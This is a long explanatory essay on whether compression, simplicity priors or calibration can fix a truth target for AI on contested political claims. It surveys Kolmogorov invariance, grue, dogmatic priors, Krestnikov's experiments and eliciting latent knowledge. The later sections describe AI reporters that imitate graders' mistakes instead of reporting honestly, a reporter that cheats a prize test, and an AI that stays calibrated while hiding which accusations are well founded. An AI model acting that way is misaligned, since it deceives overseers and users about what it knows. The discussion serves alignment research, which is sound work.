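If the translator in each direction is 100 bits long, the theorem allows the lead to shift by up to 200 bits, so changing the language could reverse any smaller lead. In the invented 50-state panel, the minimum-wage effect raises the log-likelihood by 2.42, or about 3.5 bits. If the estimate stayed the same and its standard error shrank as usual with more data, researchers would need more than 570 years of figures from all 50 states to reach 200 bits.

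The usual shift is much smaller than this maximum, because rival hypotheses have a lot in common. Two regressions that differ by one term need the same arithmetic and fitting routine, so a clumsy language lengthens both by about the same amount. But the verdict in the panel depended on a difference of about one bit, so even a small shift could reverse it. Translators can also be far longer than 100 bits. Mahoney puts the translator for English at about a billion bits, which would allow the probability to change by a factor of about 10^300,000,000.

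### Rigging a language

Müller gives an extreme example in which s is the record of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary computer, the probability that a random program prints s is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second computer prints s if its input starts with 0. If the input starts with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer is also universal, since it can run any program the ordinary one can once a 1 is added to the front. But given random input, it prints s at least half the time. Nothing in the theory of Kolmogorov complexity makes the ordinary computer a better choice.

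A political camp could use the same trick. Suppose its theory takes 300 bits in an ordinary language and the rival theory takes 200. The camp designs a language in which 0 stands for its whole theory and every other theory is written as 1 followed by its ordinary description. The camp's theory now takes 1 bit and the rival takes 201. Anyone who read the language's definition would notice the bias. A similar bias is harder to object to in a statistics package that has a one-word command for one kind of model but requires twenty lines of code for another.

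In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how a bad choice of machine can affect AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to choose its actions. Their "dogmatic prior" gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy but withholds all reward forever once the agent deviates. The agent follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it. Because it never deviates, it never sees evidence against that world, and the probability it gives to that world never falls. Such a prior can be built for almost any policy that a program can carry out. An agent with this kind of prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a well-known measure of machine intelligence.

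Systems that only predict are less vulnerable because, as Leike and Hutter point out, changing the machine alters their number of errors by at most a constant. But that constant can exceed the number of predictions in an entire dispute. The dogmatic prior also has a counterpart in politics, where the evidence often depends on what people are willing to try. A legislature that expects any increase in the minimum wage to be ruinous won't raise it, so it won't produce the figures that might change its mind.

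### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same problem in words in the 1950s. Given some future date, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims imply different colors for every emerald first examined after that date.

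The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that "grue" is more complicated than "green". Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, the definition of "green" needs the date, because "green" means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. These definitions are the translators in this case, and they are equally long in both directions.

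Observing more emeralds would not help either, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations until the date arrives. Which one is simpler depends only on the language they are written in.

Policy disputes contain less contrived cases. Suppose that no state has ever set its minimum wage above 70% of typical local pay, and that the increases so far have cost no jobs. "Minimum wages never cost jobs" and "minimum wages cost jobs only above 70% of typical pay" both fit the record. If an economist's basic variable is the minimum wage in dollars, the threshold makes the second theory longer. If the basic categories are "moderate" and "high" minimum wages, with the line at 70%, the two theories are about equally short. A legislator considering 80% needs to know which theory is right, but choosing the shorter one would make the answer depend on the economist's vocabulary.

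Goodman's solution was to favour the words used most in past predictions, which he called better entrenched. His rule therefore favours "green" over "grue", which has no record of such use. When two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence and neither uses better entrenched words, the rule selects neither. That may be the right result for the minimum wage, since economists have long measured it both in dollars and relative to typical pay, but it gives a developer no answer to reward.

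### Looking for a neutral machine

Müller tried to find out whether some machines are more natural than others. He expected unnatural machines to be hard to imitate. For example, the ordinary computer needs a million bits to imitate the one that prints the coin tosses, which needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary computer. So he imagined feeding random bits to a universal computer, which may behave like a different machine after each bit. If, in the long run, it spent a fixed share of its time behaving like each machine, those shares would be natural weights for averaging over all languages.

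Müller shows that no such shares exist by constructing an endless chain of machines in which the i-th turns into the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a process that starts on the chain has at least that chance of never coming back. The weights move ever further along the chain, leaving every machine with zero. The method works on some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

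He also argues that every similar attempt must fail, because people can always rename the things that strings describe. A physicist who records the state of a gas can list the positions of the particles first or their velocities first. Both formats hold the same information, but they produce different strings, which can have different complexities. Nothing in the mathematics favours one format. He does not prove that every conceivable method must fail, but Leike and Hutter, writing five years later, knew of no better candidate.

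A more modest proposal is to use a very small machine. A machine that can be described in 50 bits cannot contain a hidden 300-bit theory, so this would prevent the crudest rigging. Mahoney discusses machines made from as few logic gates as possible, and objects that they are extremely hard to program. One universal machine has just two states and three symbols, and by his account nobody knows how to make it print "hello world". The camp with the better programmers would therefore have an even larger advantage than usual. "Smallest" is also relative to a language, since the machine with the fewest logic gates need not be the one with the fewest states.

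Bowery would count the description of a contestant's language toward the contestant's total. He thinks this need not add much, because a fairly tiny procedure in a canonical instruction set can describe even the very different instruction set of a graphics chip. The camp with the rigged language then loses again, because the description of its language has to contain the 300-bit theory, which raises its total above 300 bits.

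Somebody still has to choose the canonical instruction set. Leike and Hutter consider a similar rule, which would admit only machines with short translators to and from a reference machine, and conclude that it just moves the choice to the reference machine. Requiring short translators also doesn't fully exclude dogmatic machines. If the dogmatic agent abandons its policy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the dogmatic machine needs just 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the translator mostly has to describe the ordinary machine and the policy, and many policies are simple.

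*Parsimonious Inference* (Duersch and Catanach, 2021) averages over a limited list of languages, giving more weight to languages that the others can simulate with short programs. This resembles Müller's method, but it works because the list is limited. If the list held only the ordinary language and the rigged one, the rigged one would get a weight of about 3 × 2^(−300), and the camp's theory would gain little more than one bit from it. Duersch and Catanach acknowledge that the subjective part is now the choice of which languages to list.

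### Drowning the constant in data

Another remedy, suggested by the invariance theorem, is to collect so much data that a few hundred bits no longer matter. This works when the hypotheses make different predictions about those data. In the invented comparison of neighbouring counties, where 70% fell behind, each county added an average of 0.078 bits to the lead of "job loss" over "no effect". About 2,600 independent counties would give a lead of more than 200 bits, which no pair of 100-bit translators could reverse.

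Bowery's pooled file would hold far more data than that, but most of it would not bear on the minimum wage. More data on births and burglaries does not help decide between two theories that agree about both. Mahoney compares the problem to measuring a tiny signal in a sea of noise. Pooling helps most with broad theories that have consequences for many kinds of data, and least with the single policy effects that people usually argue about.

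### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis thought the world itself determines which language is right. He held that the laws of nature are the true statements that best combine simplicity with information, and he saw that this definition needs a restriction on vocabulary. Eddon and Meacham retell his example in *No Work for a Theory of Universals*. Suppose the word F applies to everything in the actual world and to nothing in any other possible world. Every truth about the world then follows from the very short sentence "Everything is F", so if F is allowed, that sentence counts as the best theory of everything even though it is useless.

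Lewis's solution was to allow only words for perfectly natural properties, the fundamental ones a finished physics might list. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in those terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, those who accept this idea regard naturalness as objective, so green would be more natural than grue even if nobody had ever existed to talk about them. If they are right, there is a fact about which description language is best, and two camps could both be wrong about it.

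Pruss (2021) offers a counterexample to Lewis's measure of naturalness. Physicists can define "emits no visible light" much more easily than "green", which depends on both emitted and reflected light under normal conditions. Let "eblite" describe things that exist entirely before 2100 and emit no visible light, or exist entirely after 2100 and emit white light. By Lewis's measure, "eblite" is more natural than "green", although nobody should expect emeralds made after 2100 to glow. A defender can answer that "emits no visible light" has an even shorter definition and gives the right prediction. But that doesn't explain why people can safely make predictions with "green", which has a longer definition than "eblite".

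Natural properties are of even less use for social questions. Nobody can define "unemployed" or "crime" in terms of charge and mass, and any such definitions would be far too long to compare by length. Eddon and Meacham review philosophers who do without natural properties, some of whom make laws relative to a language, so that a statement can be a law in one language and not in another. Eddon and Meacham prefer a version in which theories are stated in the language of actual science and also judged on whether they are useful and explanatory. For a contested factual claim, the decision would then depend again on scientists' judgement, which the formula was supposed to replace.

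Lewis's later remarks suggest a more practical rule, which is to trust a model's lead only if it survives a change of language. He hoped that one set of laws would come out far ahead by any reasonable standard. If the best set was only barely ahead, he thought its theorems would hardly deserve to be called laws. He was writing about standards of simplicity, but the same attitude makes sense for languages.

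### The same choices in ordinary statistics

Researchers who use BIC or MDL to compare regressions choose a language whenever they set up a model, though they rarely think about universal computers. Units are the simplest example. Suppose a researcher analyses the 50-state panel with software whose default prior for any effect is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If teenage employment is in percentage points, the Bayes factor is about 3 to 1 in favour of an effect. If the same data are entered as a share between 0 and 1, the default means a standard deviation of 100 percentage points, and the Bayes factor is about 18 to 1 against an effect. BIC avoids this problem because its built-in prior scales with the units.

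The choice of variables can reverse a verdict in BIC too. Suppose one camp believes that a higher minimum wage makes only small firms cut jobs, and another believes that small and large firms cut them by the same percentage. A researcher can describe the outcome in either of two ways:

- the change in small firms and the change in large firms
- the average change in the two groups and the gap between them

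Each pair can be calculated from the other, like green and blue from grue and bleen. But model-selection software usually just switches each effect on or off. With the first pair, "only small firms" needs one parameter, and the software can match "both equally" only by using two. With the second pair, these counts are reversed. At 500 observations, BIC adds a penalty of 6.21 for each extra parameter. If the two theories fit about equally well, BIC favours "only small firms" by up to 22 to 1 with the first pair, and "both equally" by up to the same odds with the second.

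A careful analyst could list both one-parameter theories, and BIC would then treat them alike. But someone would have to think of both first, and dozens of variables can be combined in an enormous number of ways.

Functional form matters most when people use a model to predict something new. Raising the minimum wage from $7 to $8 is a 14% increase, while raising it from $14 to $15 is a 7% increase. A model in which job losses depend on the dollar increase predicts the same loss in both cases, but one in which they depend on the percentage increase predicts about twice the loss in the first. Both models have one parameter, so if they fit past increases equally well, they get the same BIC score.

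Duersch and Catanach observe that when data are very limited, the choice of prior becomes the main source of uncertainty in a model's predictions. Researchers can at least measure this uncertainty by repeating the analysis with other reasonable units, variables and priors, which is much easier than comparing universal computers.

### Are some categories better than others?

Ordinary words also form a description language, and political camps often fight over them. Some categories support better guesses than others, so grue does not show that every way of dividing up the world is equally good. For example, someone who hears that a person is unemployed can guess a good deal about that person's income, daily routine and plans.

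Suppose six people without jobs have chances of 70%, 60%, 50%, 30%, 20% and 10% of working a year from now. Guessing the average, 40%, for each of them gives an average squared error of 467. If they are divided into two groups of three, learning a person's group provides exactly one bit, but how useful that bit is depends on the division. If the first three have recently looked for work and the others have not, guessing each group's average cuts the error to 67. If the groups are based on surname and put the people at 70%, 50% and 20% together, the error falls only to 422.

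Good categories also shorten descriptions. Describing how often each combination of ten yes-or-no facts occurs among people takes 1,023 probabilities. If people fall into two groups, and the ten facts are independent within each group, 21 probabilities are enough: one for the share of people in the first group and ten for each group. Whether people fall into such groups does not depend on which words anyone prefers.

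On this view, once we know what we want to predict, the data determine which boundaries are best, and people who draw them elsewhere predict less accurately. Suppose a government moves a third of the unemployed into a new category called "in transition". If the public still understands "unemployed" in the old sense, the new figure misleads people just as a false one would. If everyone knows about the change, it deceives nobody, but the word is now less informative about how many people want jobs. So a government that redraws a boundary because the new total looks better is doing something close to lying, even though definitions are neither true nor false.

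The weak point is the phrase "what we want to predict", because people want to predict different things. A central bank forecasting wages may do best to count as unemployed only people who are looking for work, since they compete for jobs. A charity predicting hardship may do better to include those who have given up looking. Each category compresses the data its users care about. Squared error is also a choice, and someone who cares mainly about rare disasters would measure accuracy differently. Some boundaries serve purposes other than prediction. A law that makes people adults at 18 gives everyone a clear rule, even though people change little on that birthday.

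Compression can therefore show that a category predicts badly for every purpose its defenders can name, but it cannot settle whether to use the bank's figure or the charity's. An AI that gives both figures can also object if someone uses the bank's figure to argue that hardship has fallen.

### If each camp picks its own language

Rival camps could easily choose languages that are both reasonable and favourable to themselves. Economists would recognise both pairs of variables for small and large firms, and neither pair looks rigged. A camp could do this without being dishonest, since people who worry about small businesses naturally record them separately, which makes their theory shorter.

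Fixing the language in advance would stop people from trying ten languages and reporting the one that suits them. This works best for data that nobody has seen. But in most long-running disputes, both sides have studied the data for decades and have a good idea which variables and priors help their case. They would then argue about the language instead of, for example, the effects of the minimum wage, and whoever settled that argument would have much the same power as the captured evaluators that Evans and colleagues feared. Fixing the language in advance also holds both sides to the same standard without making that standard more likely to be right.

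The invariance theorem is better used to set how large a lead must be to count. Suppose the organisers pick a reference language and let each camp nominate any language whose translators to and from the reference are at most 100 bits long. The theorem then guarantees that a lead of more than 200 bits in the reference language will remain a lead in every nominated one. The camps would still have to agree on the reference language and the 100-bit limit, but neither could then overturn a lead that large by changing the vocabulary or claim victory on a smaller one. The lead from the 2,600 counties would exceed 200 bits if the counties really were independent. The lead from the 50-state panel would fall almost 200 bits short, so a developer who used the rule would reward an AI for saying that the panel does not settle the question.

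## Does compressing human writing recover truth or only consistency?

Counties and states supply measurements, but a language model learns about politics mostly from articles, speeches and online arguments, whose authors contradict each other. Bowery and Bengio hope that compression can separate facts from claims. If it can, the shortest description of all that text should contain the facts as well as the claims.

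Training a language model is already a form of compression. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and training adjusts the model to lower its log loss on the tokens that actually came next. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss on them is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits.

A method called arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a file of almost exactly that length. It starts with the numbers between 0 and 1 and gives each possible first word a slice as wide as its probability. It then divides the slice for the actual first word among the possible second words, and so on. After the three words the slice is 1/64 wide, and a binary fraction of about six digits can identify it. Lowering the loss therefore shortens the file, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that current training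 methods have maximum compression as their objective.

As with the prequential code, the compressed file does not have to include the model. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) proves that one training pass through a text compresses it to the sum of the losses during the pass plus the comparatively tiny length of the training program. These results describe the goal of training but do not establish what a model will learn. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) warns that the known links between prediction and compression hold for idealised learners and do not yet guarantee anything about a particular large language model.

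### Two camps in one text

Suppose a million sentences in the training text state whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs, and half say it does while half say it doesn't. A model that gives each answer a 50% probability needs one bit to encode each answer. A model that gives one camp's answer 99% needs almost no bits for that camp's answers but 6.6 bits for each of the other camp's, an average of 3.3. Favouring one camp this strongly more than triples the code length, even if that camp is right. But a model that can infer the author's camp from the earlier text with 95% accuracy needs only 0.29 bits per answer.

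A good compressor of contradictory sources has to model every camp. If 80% of the sentences come from one camp and the compressor has no evidence of which camp an author belongs to, its best prediction gives that camp's answer a probability of 80%.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes asking a language model what happens if you break a mirror. A weak model answers that the mirror is broken. A more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck, because texts that begin this way often end with that answer. The same model might well call this a superstition if asked whether it was true, since texts that raise that question tend to end differently.

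Truth can sometimes help with prediction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studied a very small model and data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model learned to distinguish true from false because this lowered its loss on later words, and experiments on pretrained language models fitted the same pattern. But the claims that appear together in a partisan article are the ones a single camp believes, so the same mechanism could teach a model to represent the author's camp instead of the truth.

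A model also has limited capacity. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* argues that training keeps only information relevant to the model's objective. A model may therefore not retain the truth about a dispute if that truth does little to predict what people write about the dispute.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, writes the description length of such a text as a sum. If a correct theory T1 supplies some of the answers and an alternative T2 supplies the rest, the total is

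L(T1) + L(T2) + L(z) + L(answers | theories, z)

where z records which theory each answer came from. If the wrong answers follow no rule, T2 is just a list of them, and it gets longer with every problem. The right answers then have an advantage. If the wrong answers follow a rule about as short as the right one, nothing in the sum favours either theory.

### Right and wrong answers to the same problems

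To test this, Krestnikov trained language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, so a solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, all the errors in the same type of problem followed one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

Researchers usually check whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one. With random errors, this pairwise test is biased. Each problem had one correct solution and an average of 12 possible wrong ones. A model that had learned only that half of all solutions are wrong would give 50% to the correct one and about 4% to each of the others, so the correct solution would win every comparison. Krestnikov instead counts every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

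share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong))

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%.

| Parameters | Random errors, pairwise test | Random errors, share | One false rule, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

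A model with 86 million parameters gave correct solutions 59.0% of the probability against random errors, and 59.4% on a second set of problems. It therefore preferred correct solutions, but by much less than the pairwise test suggests. Smaller models gave correct solutions lower shares, but this does not mean that they favoured errors, because they also spread some probability over solutions that never occurred in training. In a related test with no false solutions, the smallest model gave the correct ones only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

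No model favoured the correct solutions over solutions that followed a consistent false rule. The shares fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Frequency then determined which rule the models favoured. The smallest models favoured the false rule in 72% of pairs when it supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. The pairwise test is fair here because a single false rule gives only one wrong solution per problem. The result was similar for real text. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and the models did not favour the originals.

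### The withdrawn explanation

The first version of the paper went further and offered evidence that compression caused the preference for correct solutions. In its main experiment, the wrong solution to each problem followed one of several false rules, picked at random. Going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%. Krestnikov took this as a sign that models penalise the extra bits needed to specify which rule applies.

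The newest version withdraws that argument because the share hardly changed, from 47.9% with one false rule to 47.8% with two. The second rule had split the probability of the wrong solutions between two strings, so the correct solution could beat each of them more easily.

Another experiment made a single false rule longer by having it store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If models favoured truth because errors take more bits to describe, the share of cases in which they favoured it should have risen with the number of constants. For models with 86 million parameters, the share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as something they measured.

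Whether a model could predict which error would appear mattered more. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov scored the correct solution against the same set of possible errors and varied the rule for choosing which error appeared in the training text. When the choice was random, the share was between 54.5% and 56.8%. When a visible digit in the problem determined the error, a pattern the model could learn, the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. Patterns that depended on two or three digits were harder to learn, and the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%.

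These low shares may mean only that the models were less sure of the arithmetic, not that they had adopted the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the error used in the text. Krestnikov kept only ratios of probabilities and deleted the models, so nobody can check which explanation is right.

### From arithmetic to politics

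Political camps resemble a consistent false rule more than random errors, because an author's party predicts much of what the author writes. If Krestnikov's results carry over, a model will assign little or no more probability to the claims of a correct camp than to those of a predictably wrong one, and it will favor whichever camp publishes more. That is far from certain, because the models were small, nearly all the evidence comes from formal mathematics, and none of the experiments involved rival accounts of the real world.

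Political theories also have consequences that a false rule for expanding brackets does not. Both sides of the minimum-wage dispute must account for the same employment figures, company accounts and wage records, and a wrong theory should be less help in predicting them. Two of Krestnikov's results suggest that such links to other material might matter. The false rule with one stored constant did worse than the truth at every model size, perhaps because it spoiled only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct, although nobody has tested that explanation. When solutions included checks linking different kinds of problem, correct solutions won the pairwise test 60.5% of the time at 86 million parameters, up from 51.4%. Krestnikov did not measure the share in that case, so the improvement may be partly an artefact.

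But camps can often explain away a mismatch with a single short claim. "The official figures are rigged" covers every inconvenient figure, just as one rule could correct all the boiling-point reports from one source.

Most political text is also argument rather than measurement. In the invented comparison of a hundred neighbouring counties, the "job loss" model shortened the description of the results by 7.8 bits. Recognising an author's camp saves 0.71 bits on each partisan sentence, or 710,000 bits over a million of them. A good enough compressor would learn both patterns, but it might use what it learned about jobs only to predict employment tables, and not to answer questions about the minimum wage.

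### What a model represents and what it reports

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get a model to report what it has worked out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions, and people judge the predicted videos. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the AI presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions. They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answers.

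Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training: a direct translator, which puts into words what the AI has worked out about the room, and a human simulator, which answers with what a person would conclude from the video. They give identical answers as long as people are right, so the training scores can't be used to tell them apart. Their answers differ when the video fools people. If people also make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistakes.

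A direct translator would report what the model had inferred about the minimum wage from all its data, while a human simulator would report what the graders believe about it.

Some evidence suggests that models contain such knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that patterns in their internal activity track truth. It proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, with the quality stated each time, and then asking for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. The model would have to extrapolate beyond every evaluator in its training, and it would have little to extrapolate from if those evaluators shared a political bias.

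### Which reporter is simpler?

Both reporters fit the training answers, so a simplicity criterion might help choose between them. It might favor the direct translator because that reporter has less to do. The AI has already worked out where the diamond is, so the translator only has to look up the answer and put it into words, while a simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes the hope that honest answering is natural and simple for an AI to learn, and reports that many optimistic researchers expected something like this.

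Christiano also gives a reason to doubt this. An AI that already predicts people can reuse that machinery to answer questions, but may need new machinery to translate its own representations into language. Language models are in this position because they spend most of their training predicting what people write.

Translating an AI's model of the world into human concepts can also take a long program. Astral Codex Ten recounts an example from Christiano and colleagues in which an AI represents the vault atom by atom. To say where the diamond is, a translator would have to find the right atoms and recognise that together they make up a diamond. If the AI's model is detailed enough, this could take a longer program than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues concede that the example is unrealistic, but expect other mismatches between human concepts and an AI's to cause the same problem.

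Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, compares the lengths of the two reporters in bits. Both contain the same world model W and the same procedure for drawing conclusions from it, so only the last step makes their lengths differ. The honest version, f+, has to translate between the AI's internal statements and English. The imitating version, f−, only has to look up what W implies a person would say in reply to the question, and it can treat the question as a string of characters without interpreting it. Considered alone, f+ is therefore longer.

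However, W contains people who speak English, and f+ might borrow their knowledge of the language. The comparison that matters is between

K(f+ | W) and K(f− | W)

which are the lengths of the two steps when W is already available. Hubinger thinks borrowing could very plausibly close the gap, but the result would then be a tie, not a win for honesty. Borrowing would fail if W represented people as networks of neurons, because f+ could not easily read a dictionary off the neurons. It would also fail if the human knowledge in W came with human biases. The shortest way to borrow it would be to copy the mistakes too, and the "honest" reporter would then repeat the same falsehoods as the imitator.

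That last possibility is especially worrying in politics, where people's mistakes are often part of how they talk about a subject. Nobody knows which reporter would be shorter in a real model.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked, invited outside proposals for solutions. According to Astral Codex Ten, it received 197 and awarded 32 prizes worth $274,000. One idea was to reward reporters that give answers that are hard to predict or that respond to changes in the AI's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator ignores that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could cheat by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. Where simulating a person is much simpler than translating the AI's internal state, this trick is also simpler than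 translating it.

### Feedback that depends only on behaviour

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved that rewarding an AI's answers cannot guarantee honesty, even if every reward in training is correct. They define an honest answer as the one most probable according to the AI's own model of the world. In training, an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess. They call an AI that always gives this guess an evaluation simulator, a broader version of the human simulator.

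Their example is an AI trained to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels all the training examples correctly. Later, the AI must judge code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

1. Throughout training, the true answer and the engineer's answer are the same, so rewarding either would favour the same behaviour.
2. An evaluation simulator therefore gets full marks in training, as an honest AI does.
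3. A training method that is indifferent between AIs with full marks may produce either of them.
4. On the subtle bug, the evaluation simulator says that the code is correct, because the engineer would think so.

The theorem assumes that the AI performs as well as possible on the training objective and is not mistaken about what it directly observes. It also assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question refers unambiguously to one of them, and that each answer names a single value, such as "correct", not a probability. Most of these assumptions make the developers' task easier. For example, an AI with concepts unlike theirs would be harder to question.

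The theorem depends mostly on the indifference in step 3. It shows only that full marks do not guarantee an honest AI, not that one is impossible or even unlikely. A method that also examined the AI's internal workings, or that favoured shorter programs, would not be indifferent. A simplicity criterion is therefore one possible way around the theorem, but if Christiano and Hubinger's arguments are right, it could just as well select the evaluation simulator.

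A companion theorem poses a greater problem for using simplicity to settle contested factual claims. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, meaning mistakes the AI can predict, then every AI that performs as well as possible is an evaluation simulator. Matching the evaluator earns more reward than answering honestly, so there is no tie for simplicity to break. The theorem also requires that the best answers depend on how the world is and that giving an answer does not change the facts that determine the reward. Both conditions hold in many question-answering tasks.

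An AI can probably learn to predict graders' mistakes about politics, because a grader's party predicts many of the labels. Friedl and colleagues note that unpredictable mistakes are less harmful, since an AI that cannot anticipate them may still do best by giving its honest best guess. Hiring more graders averages out unpredictable mistakes but leaves any bias that most graders share.

An honest AI can still be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable AI's honest answers are all true if its observations settle the question with certainty, but the evidence on minimum wages is not that conclusive. They compare the AI to a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If an infallible video review checked every decision after the match and rewarded the correct ones, the referee would do best by giving an honest best guess, even though some guesses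 would be wrong. For an AI, the closest equivalent to that review is a later event that settles the question, whatever its graders believed.

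## Could calibration set the target instead?

Developers can replace some of the grading that people do badly by checking an AI's forecasts against what happens. For example, the AI states a probability that the murder rate will fall next year, and when the figures are published, training rewards it according to how close its probability came. After thousands of such questions the AI should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims it considers 70% likely turn out to be true. The truth target for a contested factual claim would then be a probability from an AI with a record of accurate forecasts, and no grader would have to decide in advance which side is right.

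### Scores that make honesty pay

A scoring rule converts a probability and an outcome into a penalty. Suppose an AI gives a claim the probability q, and y is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. The two usual penalties are

Brier score: (q − y)^2

Log loss: −log2 q if the claim comes true, −log2(1 − q) if it doesn't

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that an AI can expect the lowest penalty if it reports the probability it really believes. If it believes p and reports q, its expected Brier score is

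p(1 − q)^2 + (1 − p)q^2 = (q − p)^2 + p(1 − p)

The reported probability q affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p. Expected log loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q). This again gives q = p.

Some sensible-looking penalties, such as the plain distance between q and y, are not proper. If the AI believes a claim is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.42 under this measure, while reporting 100% gives only 0.30, so the AI would learn to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. Under log loss, reporting 99% instead of 70% raises it from 0.88 bits to 2.0, and reporting 100% risks an infinite penalty.

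Under a proper scoring rule, an AI expects its best score when it states its actual beliefs, so nobody has to inspect them. But this incentive exists only for questions whose outcomes will become known.

### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose 30% of the claims in a test are true. An AI that says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another AI says 90% for a quarter of the claims, of which 90% are true, and 10% for the rest, of which 10% are true. It is equally well calibrated, but its Brier score is better, at 0.09, because unlike the first AI it distinguishes claims that are likely to be true from claims that aren't.

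Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, divide the Brier score into two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often claims assigned that probability came true. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among claims assigned the same probability. Both AIs have a calibration score of zero, so the difference between 0.21 and 0.09 comes entirely from refinement.

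A forecaster who knows nothing at all can pass a calibration test. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does, without studying the weather. One simple method works like this:

1. The forecaster uses only whole percentages and records how often it has rained after each of them.
2. Rain cannot follow a forecast of 0% less often than stated, or a forecast of 100% more often than stated. So somewhere on the scale are two neighbours, say 40% and 41%, where rain has come at least as often as stated after the lower one and no more often than stated after the higher one.
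3. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with odds that depend on the size of the two past errors. Whether or not it rains, the expected effects on the two records almost cancel, so large errors never build up.

The forecaster has to randomise. Otherwise an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%.

Forecasters who do know something can also abuse the test. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) finds that an expert who wants to influence a decision-maker, and has to stay calibrated, can sometimes gain by giving forecasts that are right on average but less informative than the truth. Suppose there are 40 accusations against a government, ten of them 90% likely to be true and thirty 10% likely. An AI that wanted to protect the government could say 30% for all 40. About twelve would turn out to be true, so the AI would be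 calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't distinguish the ten well-founded accusations from the rest.

The Brier score would penalise that AI, which is why Foster and Hart recommend testing experts by the whole score. They also show that calibration is easy to add afterwards. If it rained after only 40% of a forecaster's 70% forecasts, anyone can change the next 70% forecast to 40%. Repeating this correction as more results come in lowers the Brier score by about the amount of the calibration score, and requires no knowledge of the subject. A developer can therefore correct an AI's calibration easily, but has to get the AI's knowledge of the subject from another source.

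Another safeguard is to test several experts together. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a cross-calibration test, which checks how often it rained on the days with each combination of forecasts, such as 70% from one expert and 20% from another. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass. If such an expert takes part, an ignorant one will pass only in exceptional cases.

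### Training on outcomes

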